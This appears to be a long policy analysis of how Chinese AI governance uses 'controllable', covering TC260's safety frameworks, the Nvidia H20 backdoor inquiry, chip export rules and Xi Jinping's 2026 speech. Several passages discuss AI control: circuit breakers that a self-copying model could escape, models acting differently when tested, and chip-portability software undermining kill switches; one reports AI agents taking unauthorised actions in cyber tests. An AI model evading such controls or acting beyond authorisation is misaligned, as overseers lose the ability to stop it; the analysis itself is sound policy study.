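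The new version adds the principle of "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). According to the text in Tsinghua CISS's glossary, its aims are to keep the technology's development "safe, reliable, and controllable", to prevent a loss of control that could threaten human survival, and to keep AI always under human control. The principles in Version 1.0 did not include "controllable" and called for AI that was "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent".

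This sentence gives the system-control reading much firmer support than anything in the 2017 plan or the reports of Xi's Politburo sessions. It places the formula beside the danger it is meant to prevent, while readers of the earlier texts have to infer the meaning of "controllable" from nearby subjects. It shows that by 2025 a body under China's main internet regulator could use the formula to address AI escaping human control, but not that Xi meant the same thing in 2018.

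In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe the Party's fear as one of AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". A Party official could support an off switch both because AI might endanger humanity and because it might endanger the Party. Either motive would lead to the same switch, but the two might lead to different decisions about when to use it.

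Version 2.0 keeps the first version's two categories and adds a third for "derivative" risks, the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists job losses, heavy electricity use, a decline in students' creativity and self-aware AI beyond human control among these risks. The last scenario is close to the one in the 2024 version, but the drafters now write that they cannot rule out a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. This affects the remedies, because a sudden leap might not give regulators the warning signs they could wait for if progress were gradual.

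The measures against loss of control come at several stages:

- **Before release:** Developers align a model with human values and regularly test whether it could get out of control.
- **During use:** People keep the final say at critical stages, while operators monitor the system for new risks.
- **In an emergency:** Operators can use "circuit breakers and one-click control".

The framework's new appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote on the Cyberspace Administration's website that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, which Wang called a "major leap". Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, thought the framework had brought existential risks into policy. Both wrote their commentaries to promote the framework, so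 they had reason to emphasise what was new.

The framework's "circuit breaker" presumably stops an AI system automatically when it crosses a set limit, while "one-click control" lets a person stop it. If the electricity company's AI ordered an extreme change in voltage, a breaker could block the command and return control of the grid to its engineers. These controls are useful against ordinary malfunctions but much less useful in the scenario the framework describes, in which AI gathers outside resources and copies itself, because a button in the control room cannot stop a copy on someone else's server. Testing before release is better suited to that danger, provided that the model does not behave differently when it detects a test.

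### Where the two dangers meet

Version 2.0 also treats supply-chain security separately from loss of control. Geopolitechs lists kill switches among the framework's technical measures, and open-source and supply-chain security among its governance measures. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the framework also grades risks at five levels, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on what an AI system is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Origin is not a factor, so a Chinese model and an equally capable American one would get the same grade for the same use at the same scale.

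Backdoors are harder to classify as either a supplier risk or a risk from the AI's own behavior, because a supplier could plant one that makes a model disobey its user on a signal. TC260 lists deliberate backdoors in AI development tools alongside supply-chain risk. It also warns that a flaw in one model can pass to others built from it. A Chinese company that adapts a foreign model therefore has reason to care where the model came from, even if nobody can withdraw it.

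Remedies for one danger can also make the other worse. In version 1.0, TC260 recommends using open-source technology to secure supply. But once a company has downloaded an open model, the developer cannot switch it off if it proves dangerous. In version 2.0, TC260 acknowledges that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Sheehan and Singer find its response unsatisfying because it mainly asks for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

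*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, also treats export controls separately from AI security risks. Its summary discusses export controls under competition between great powers and describes their harm as higher costs and less freedom for smaller countries. A separate part of the study covers AI security risks, with chapters on the technology, its applications and its effects on society.

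### What is binding

The 2019 principles, the 2021 norms and the framework are not legally binding. The norms took effect on publication, but they contain no penalties, and other bodies "may" write more specific rules based on them. The Cyberspace Administration calls version 2.0 of the framework a "technical document", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by scientists from many countries, treats it as non-binding guidance.

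Sheehan and Singer argue that China made its binding AI rules, including the 2023 measures on generative AI, mainly to control politically sensitive content. The AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law provides for risk assessment but sets no test of human control. The most precise official statements about stopping an AI system are therefore in non-binding documents.

The framework's advice can become standards, however. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and those on labelling AI-generated content have since come into force. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer see this as a sign that the framework is mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, despite its English translation and diplomatic language. That makes it better evidence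 of what Chinese experts think than a text written for foreign governments.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard on the safety of generative AI services from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires sampling of answers, which can show whether a chatbot refuses forbidden questions but not whether anyone could stop an AI agent halfway through a task.

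Voluntary schemes come closer to testing for loss of control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, and its thresholds cover cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. The two organisations published a second edition in July 2026, which the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites. A developer could use these thresholds to decide whether to release a model, but neither organisation can force it to do so. Seventeen Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024.

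### Version 3.0 and the missing tests

TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026. The official notice, in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), describes the framework's guiding principle as strengthening risk awareness and ensuring that AI is 安全可控 ("secure and controllable"). It does not define the phrase and mentions only classifying and responding to risks.

Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework covers data, algorithms, models, applications and the supply chain, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Companies are to build safety into every step from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun, of a state institute that helped write the framework, described three layers of checks: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Testers are also to change the content and scope of their tests as the technology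 develops.

Many of those tests are not yet routine. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Backdoors are an old procurement concern that now extends to AI software, where an anonymous programmer could plant one as easily as a foreign company. Wang did not mention testing whether people can interrupt an AI system or take over from it, although the 2024 ISO/IEC specification describes how to do that.

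## The Nvidia H20 chip inquiry and the turn to domestic AI chips

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, an AI processor designed for Chinese customers. The inquiry concerned whether AI hardware was "controllable" in the older sense used in procurement. Officials feared that a foreign supplier or its government might control a chip in a Chinese data centre, and did not raise the behaviour of the AI model running on it.

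### The chip clause in the 2023 rules on generative AI

China's AI rules had encouraged the use of "secure and trustworthy" (安全可信) chips since 2023, under Article 6 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued that year. The article also encourages the use of secure and trustworthy software, tools, computing power and data resources, as well as indigenous innovation (自主创新) in algorithms, frameworks and chips. The Cybersecurity Law uses the same phrase, "secure and trustworthy", and in 2017 the Administration equated it with the two "controllable" phrases.

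China's main binding rules on chatbots therefore now included terms from procurement policy, but only as encouragement. A company could run its chatbot on Nvidia chips without breaking the rules, and Article 6 does not explain how to tell whether a chip is trustworthy.

In early 2024, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, issued a standard for generative AI services. Besides checking for prohibited content, developers must assess the supply-chain security of the hardware their models run on, mainly whether supplies will be continuous and stable. CSET points out that the hardware clause was missing from the October 2023 draft.

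The same committee had scored continuity of supply in 2018, so the clause ties AI regulation to the older procurement policy. But here the committee presented the test as a matter of supply-chain security, not as part of what makes a model controllable.

### A chip designed around an export rule

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. The 2023 rules rely largely on a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of roughly 15,800, far above the main limit of 4,800. The H20 scores about 2,400, but Nvidia gave it fast memory, which made it useful for inference, or running a trained model.

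Washington effectively banned H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. Nvidia then ordered 300,000 of the chips from its manufacturer, TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited by the broadcaster Deutsche Welle (2025).

The reversal was not entirely welcome in China. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that US cabinet members Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick publicly described the H20 as well behind Nvidia's best chips and argued that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. China's commerce ministry denied that China had asked for the ban to end.

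On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned on social media that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips, through which they could control devices remotely. It suggested that people in key posts who handle secrets use "domestically developed controllable chips", in Geopolitechs' translation. The original Chinese phrase was presumably some form of "indigenous and controllable".

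The Administration summoned Nvidia ten days later over security concerns. Its statement said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry "tracking and location" functions, and that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that Nvidia had to explain the risks and submit supporting material.

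Public US proposals supported the first ground. In May, Senator Tom Cotton proposed a bill that would make the Commerce Department require location checks on export-controlled AI chips. The bill also left room for later measures such as remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. In late July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern.

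A summons is a lighter step than the formal review that Micron failed in 2023, and Chinese law does not treat it as a penalty. Geopolitechs put the maximum fine for a company for the violations in question at 500,000 yuan, a trivial sum for Nvidia. The threat to its sales was much more serious, since customers could expect a formal review to follow.

### How a chip could report its location or stop working

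A location check can rely on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware to prove its identity. The server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

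The method is much better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at detecting that it is elsewhere, because a slow response may mean either that the chip is in China or that the network is congested. The check need not reveal anything about the data the chip is processing, although a Chinese military laboratory might consider the location itself secret.

Remote disabling could work in two main ways. A manufacturer could build in a hidden command that stops the chip, but the command would need a way to reach it, so a data centre with no outside connection would be fairly safe. Or the chip could need a new digital licence every few months and slow down or fail to start without one. Disconnecting the chip would not help in that case, because the old licence would still expire. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes an American proposal that combined location checks with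 startup restrictions, which might stop a smuggled chip from booting.

The Administration's 2017 definition of "controllable" applies closely to both functions. A chip that reported its position without permission would violate the user's control over information, and one that a supplier could stop would violate the user's control over the system. The definition would apply equally if the manufacturer had a good motive, such as catching smugglers.

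### What evidence each side published

The Administration published no technical evidence with its statement, so independent engineers had nothing to reproduce. It did not name a faulty component, an affected version of the chip's software, or the American experts. Even if Nvidia's technology was "mature," as the statement claimed, that would not show that Nvidia had put it in the H20, which the company designed before Cotton's bill existed.

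Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips contain no backdoors and give nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, added in a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that Nvidia's processors should not have such features either. Reber compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He also cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found flaws in it that outsiders could exploit.

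Reber aimed his argument at least as much at Washington as at Beijing. It is a good argument against building a kill switch, because a hacker who stole the keys could shut down computers in hospitals and airports as well as those of smugglers. The argument is weak evidence about the H20, since Nvidia would lose most of its Chinese business by admitting to a backdoor, and no outsider can confirm from a blog post that a chip with tens of billions of transistors lacks one. Neither side's public case settles whether the H20 has a backdoor, though the accuser would normally be expected to present evidence first.

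No ruling like the one against Micron seems to have followed. Instead, officials sent companies notices over the next few weeks discouraging them from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that they discouraged its use most strongly for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. That emphasis makes sense if officials were worried about spying or sabotage.

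### Limits on data centres and on the H200

The next restriction was broader. In November 2025 two people told Reuters that the government had issued guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, according to the story as published by Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

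Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, so the guidance could reach far into the private sector. A private technology company in the northwest had to suspend a project because the plans called for Nvidia chips. But the sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide, and they did not name the agency behind it.

Donald Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 percent cut for the US Treasury. By May 2026 Washington had approved about ten companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The main obstacle was now Chinese government approval. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that the state planning commission had to approve every purchase, and that ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 chips by August, out of American allowances of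 up to 100,000. Regulators wanted most of the rest kept in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers for training models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese processors for inference. On the mainland's unofficial market, the price of a server with eight H200s tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan.

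Chinese companies still wanted American chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that export rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

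### The Five-Year Plan and a national computing grid

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, runs to 2030. The Party's proposals for the plan had called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software, and for a more efficient supply of computing power. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, describes the country's AI strategy as built around expanding domestic capacity in the infrastructure and resources AI needs.

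The plan binds government bodies. Under a new planning law, ministries and local governments must draw up their own arrangements to carry it out, and central funds go first to its major projects. A private company can use Nvidia chips without breaking the plan, but subsidies, land and electricity may go to a competitor that uses Huawei's.

In June 2026 the press reported a far more concrete plan, a national grid of data centres costing about $295 billion. Udinmwen (2026) describes the grid as "all powered by domestically-made silicon" in the headline of *China wants to spend nearly $300 billion on a national data center*, but the summary has "mostly" instead of "all". The difference matters because even a few foreign chips could be disproportionately valuable if used for the hardest training jobs. The planned spending is nearly three times the roughly $100 billion in state funding that Reuters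 had traced to AI data centres since 2021, and Chinese factories may struggle to make enough chips for the grid.

### The American rule on renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's best chips by renting them in data centres in other countries. The older export rules often did not prevent this because the chips never entered China. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department filed a rule to close that route, and it took effect three days later. The department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments.

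According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H200 chips at about 15,800 units each. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites that share resources as one system.

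A Malaysian company running 1,000 H200s for Alibaba would be over the limit, so new chips for that purpose would need a licence. The company would also have 90 days to get a licence for the service it already provides, or it might "face future export restrictions". The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

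China's commerce ministry objected the day after the filing, saying the measures disrupted global supply chains. The rule also gives Chinese officials a much better argument for domestic chips than the H20 inquiry did, because Washington can take computing power away from Alibaba in Malaysia through a public regulation, without a hidden circuit in the hardware.

### Which models were trained on Chinese chips

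Developers use chips at three stages. Pre-training, which takes the most computing power, teaches a model general patterns from a very large dataset. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, and inference is the use of the finished model. Announcements that a model is "powered by" Chinese chips often concern only inference.

In mid-June, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that Chinese chips were common for inference but that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on them. That soon changed, and Chi and Xu (2026), in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, list several models that developers pre-trained on domestic hardware. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper that tends to favor good news about Chinese chips, but its examples are specific. Another Global Times report, *Chinese chipmakers,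 AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), mostly describes models that run on Chinese chips.

| Model | Developer | Use of Chinese chips | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | Full training | 50,000 chips |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | Full training and inference | 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips |
| Seed-OSS series | ByteDance | Pre-training | Not given |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Zhipu | Inference in a trial before release | 100,000 chips |
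| SenseNova Loop-9B | SenseTime | Adapted for inference on the day of release | Chips from more than 10 makers |

China Telecom's model is the clearest example of a model built with both Chinese hardware and Chinese software. Its engineers used Huawei's programming framework, MindSpore, instead of the American framework PyTorch, and changed the model's design to suit the strengths of Huawei's Ascend chips. As a result, training ran 15 to 30 percent faster. The model has 285 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and uses about 17 billion of them at a time.

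Training one model on 50,000 chips is a more impressive achievement than running inference on the 100,000 in the GLM row, the largest number in the table. Zhipu used those 100,000 chips to process 62 trillion tokens (fragments of text) for users in a trial. Inference divides into separate requests, so an operator can spread it over many weaker chips. In pre-training, the chips must constantly exchange results, and slow connections or a few failures can hold up the whole cluster.

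Inference on Chinese chips is already a business. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve models on Ascend chips. Chi and Xu report that one Ascend chip earned about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices.

### The computing gap

China's total AI computing power reached 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second.) Data centres received about 2 million AI chips in the first half of the year, and a growing share of them were Chinese. That is close to the pace of 2025, so much of the growth in computing power presumably came from better chips.

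The stockpile in Hong Kong gives a sense of how much computing power the import limits keep out of use. A thousand H200s provide about one exaflop at 16-bit precision, so 600,000 would provide roughly 600 exaflops. If the national total is measured at the same precision, as is usual in Chinese statistics, using these chips would raise that total by nearly a quarter.

The chip shortage affects AI developers. Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, rated its new M4 model 50 out of 100 in December and blamed limited computing power. His engineers had redesigned the model so that only about 0.2 percent of the data enters its calculations, and Yan said its efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months. Scarcity can evidently lead to good engineering, but competitors with more chips can copy these techniques and still have more computing power.

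Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites a CNBC report that tighter limits on access to Nvidia chips and efforts to stop Chinese developers from training on American models' answers could widen the gap between the two countries' leading models through 2027. Telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang agreed that the gap could last for some time and named the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, as the remaining bottleneck in manufacturing.

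### Security, industrial policy or bargaining

The security explanation has the most support for the summer of 2025. Officials could point to published American proposals for tracking chips, and they gave their firmest advice about the most sensitive work. They could have acted out of concern that a later chip or software update might introduce a backdoor, even if they did not believe the H20 already had one.

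Fear of backdoors does not explain the H200 policy well. A chip in Hong Kong could leak a company's data as easily as one in Shenzhen, so keeping the stockpile off the mainland does little to protect that data. Using a suspect chip for training is not obviously safe either, since a training cluster holds a developer's data and its unfinished model.

Allowing foreign chips for training but not inference makes more sense as industrial policy. It would admit imports where Chinese products are weakest and protect the inference market for Huawei and its Chinese competitors, which can already supply much of it. Revenue from inference chips would help them develop better training chips.

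The same division also suits a government worried about supply. If Washington disabled or stopped supporting the chips in a training cluster, the developer would lose time on its next model but keep its finished ones. Losing the chips that run a hospital's AI would stop the service immediately. Security of supply and industrial policy are therefore reasons for nearly the same purchases, so the import limits cannot show which mattered more to the officials who set them.

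Bargaining is harder to establish as a motive, because the evidence is mostly timing. The summons came during trade talks, and the data-centre guidance became public within a week of reports on talks between Trump and Xi. China may have wanted to show that it could manage without American chips, or to hold out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, which Trump had refused to sell. But a government that mainly wanted access to the H200 would probably have accepted the chips once Washington released them, rather than leave 600,000 in storage while developers complained of shortages.

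American officials and executives strengthened China's case for self-reliance. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued to Trump that keeping China's AI industry dependent on American hardware served American interests. Chinese planners could see that argument as a good reason not to buy Nvidia's chips, even if they believed the company's denial about backdoors.

### Whether a Chinese chip makes its model controllable

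A model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights (the parameters set in training) and the software around it. An operator can run the same weights on Nvidia or Huawei chips and get nearly the same answers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for instance, has public weights and runs on several of Huawei's Ascend systems. Moving it from an American processor to a Chinese one would not prevent a harmful action such as deleting a hospital's records.

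Where a chip was designed also makes little difference to whether its operator can shut down a model running on it. Technicians in Guizhou can cut the power to an Nvidia H20 as easily as to a Huawei Ascend, and nobody in California can stop them. Physical access to the hardware matters more. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia is less able to shut down a model than one that owns them in China, because it depends on the data center's staff.

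Chinese chips could help in one way, because a government that can instruct the chipmaker could require the functions that the Administration suspected in the H20. The technology would be the same as in Cotton's proposal, but the Chinese government would control it. Chips that reported their location would help regulators find an undeclared training cluster, and expiring licences could stop a model that had copied itself onto servers its owner did not control. TC260's framework calls for "circuit breakers and one-click control", and a model would find it harder to bypass a switch in hardware than one in software.

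No published Chinese rule appears to require this, and the state's tests of domestic chips do not cover whether anyone could use the chip to stop a model. Reber's objection would apply to a Huawei kill switch as much as to an Nvidia one, since whoever stole the keys could shut down Chinese hospitals.

Some of the work on independence from foreign suppliers would also make such a switch less effective. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has developed FlagOS, software that supports 35 AI chips from 21 makers and can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day. This is very useful to a company that has lost its supplier, but it also means that if a regulator disabled one brand of chip to stop a model, the model could be running on another brand within a day.

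## Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech and the dispute over its meaning

On 17 July 2026, in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping applied 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") to AI and called in the same paragraph for AI to stay under human control. The 2014 bank rules had used the same four characters for servers and software. Analysts knew Xi's remarks at the 2018 and 2025 Politburo sessions only through Xinhua's summaries. For the 2026 speech, they had a full text in Chinese and English, but they still disagreed about what Xi wanted to control.

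### The Chinese text and the official English

The bilingual text, Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), mentions control in four places:

| Place in the speech | Chinese | Official English | Subjects nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the second of four points | 确保安全可控 | "ensure that AI is secure and controllable" | Awareness of risk |
| Later in the same paragraph | 始终处于人类控制之下 | "always under human control" | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response, misuse |
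| Passage on China's own policies | 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, secure and controllable" | Laws, ethics, the pace of development |
| Closing passage | 防范失控 | "forestall loss of control" | The speed of AI progress |

The Chinese adjectives in the third row are the same as in the 2018 and 2025 formula. 可靠 means "reliable", but the official English is "safe, secure and controllable". The translators may have translated *anquan* as both "safe" and "secure" and dropped the second adjective. A reader who compared only the English versions might think Xi had revised the formula.

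The same sentence begins with 发展和安全并重, which gives development and security equal weight. In the English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", so Xi sounds more preoccupied with safety than he does in Chinese. In the closing passage, he sounds less concerned with safety in English. He said in Chinese that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control. The English version has "constantly refine" instead, which weakens the link between the pace of progress and the safeguards.

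Xi did not use "indigenous and controllable" (自主可控) or mention chips. He was speaking to foreign officials and offering them cooperation, so the omission is weak evidence of his priorities at home. Chinese policy writers had not given up the older idea. A 2026 commentary on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, argued that American restrictions made "independent and controllable" technology more urgent for China.

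Xi did refer to supply indirectly. At the end of the paragraph on risk, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, calls this a "not too subtle dig at the US". In a recent example, Washington ordered the American company Anthropic in June to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable.

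A Chinese bank that had relied on Fable would have faced a danger familiar from the 2014 rules. But Xi's remedy was for other governments to stop imposing such restrictions, a further demand that he introduced with 同时 ("at the same time"). He had just listed laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, none of which would get China a chip or a model that Washington had withheld. The supply-chain reading therefore explains only one sentence of the paragraph.

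### How much is new

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, warns against assuming that "control" has a single meaning. It may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, Arcesati writes in DigiChina's collection of comments on the speech. Arcesati sees the explicit mention of 失控 ("loss of control"), which probably refers to AI systems misbehaving, as new. Xi had raised the danger in January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general, but the July speech was his first known mention of it for AI in particular.

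Xi's use of the term was new, though TC260 had already made preventing loss of control a principle of its 2025 framework. Sheehan traces the wording about human control to the 2021 ethics norms and then to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. An official in a dispute over regulation, or a scientist applying for a large grant to test AI systems, can now cite Xi.

Sheehan also says that "controllable" in the AI policy of the 2010s vaguely meant state control over the "AI stack" (the chips, software and models that AI needs). The 2017 AI plan fits this description rather poorly. In Sheehan's account, explicit concern about humanity losing control appeared in the early 2020s, and officials now also use "controllable" for industrial systems. This industrial use calls for caution, because Chinese writers sometimes use *shikong* for an AI-run industrial system that goes wrong.

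Xi's closing sentence seems to be about more than factory accidents, because he tied the need for safeguards to the speed of AI progress. A software fault in a steel mill can be dangerous even if the technology has not changed for years. A danger that grows as AI improves could come from an AI that becomes more capable than its supervisors, or from criminals or foreign agencies with better tools. The system-control reading is therefore the most natural one here, but not the only one.

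Arcesati does not think the speech shows that Chinese leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) could hint at this worry, since a model with the wrong goals would have an inherent flaw. Sheehan thinks the expression first became prominent with version 2.0 of TC260's framework. The committee has applied "inherent" to risks ranging from flawed algorithms to interrupted chip supplies, so the term could include misalignment, but Xi's use of it does not show that he had misalignment in mind. He did not mention AI that deceives people or copies itself.

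Some people around the leadership do discuss such dangers. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), a commentator from the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, interviewed the AI researcher Zeng Yi about why safety should come first in developing superintelligence. China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own. After the speech, Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University, connected Xi's remarks with a British report of 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled cyber tests in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the tests caused no known harm. Dong evidently took Xi to be concerned with how AI systems behave, but this is not an official interpretation.

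Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same collection as Arcesati, pays more attention to where Xi placed safety in the speech. Leaders used to mention it near the end of their remarks or in a list with other topics, but Xi made it one of his four main points. Lu sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and suggests two reasons for it: Chinese models are now close to the best in the world, so their dangers seem less remote, and China needs to reassure foreign governments if it wants to lead on AI governance.

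The text supports Lu on placement, although the change began earlier. In April 2025 Xi had already devoted a separate passage to AI risk, with much the same list of monitoring, warning and emergency measures. He had also given a similar warning to Chinese scientists on 8 July, telling them that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI was increasingly evident, so the wish to impress foreigners cannot be the whole explanation. According to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), his tone had moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Lu acknowledges that it is too early to tell whether action will follow, and that China still makes only modest demands of developers of general-purpose models.

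### Losing control without a disobedient machine

Another idea of human control appeared in Qiushi, the Party's leading theoretical journal, two days before the speech. *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans* (2026), published under the pen name Wen Ping, expresses a fear that people will stop making their own judgments and submit to whatever an algorithm produces. The essay describes a deeper danger that AI will decide who receives information, resources and opportunities in ways the public can neither understand nor question.

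Suppose a bank uses AI to assess loan applications, and its clerks accept every recommendation. The bank's engineers can predict what the system will do, correct it and switch it off, so it is under control in TC260's sense. Wen would still object, because the clerks no longer exercise judgment and the applicants cannot challenge a refusal. Wen proposes ethics reviews, traceable and explainable AI decisions, legal responsibility for companies, and better public understanding of algorithms.

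Wen's argument comes from Marx, who saw machines as extensions of human powers. On this view, a machine should not be "alienated" (异化) into a force that dominates the people who made it. The 2017 AI plan used the same word in the term "robot alienation", which it did not explain. The term may therefore refer to this Marxist idea rather than to a robot rebellion. In the Marxist sense, people can become subordinate even to a machine that works perfectly.

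Wen's essay resembles the speech in places. Xi called for AI to be a "trusted tool for humanity", which is close to Wen's title. Wen wrote that the more powerful the technology is, the more promptly institutions and rules must keep up, and Xi used the same construction in his sentence on loss of control. The construction is common in official Chinese, so the resemblance does not show that the two texts shared a drafter. It does suggest that an official could understand "loss of control" as a failure of rules to keep pace with technology.

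Arcesati concludes that the essay, taken at face value, suggests the Party favours a broad definition of human control that includes human judgment and power. This helps explain why Xi asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", but not why he called for emergency response systems, since a gradual decline in clerks' independent thinking is not an emergency. Wen did not use the term *shikong* ("loss of control"), so the essay cannot show what Xi meant by it.

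### Political security

A year before the speech, Alex Colville of the China Media Project argued that foreign researchers were too quick to believe that China shared their worries about AI. His evidence was China's 2025 safety standard for generative AI. The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. It lists 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

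Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two named none and praised government policy instead. The third, Alibaba's Qwen3, recommended some programmes but also praised the policy. The test was small, but it illustrates how different the two ideas of safety can be. A chatbot that evades the question is fully controllable because it does what its developer trained it to do, even if a foreign researcher objects to the answer.

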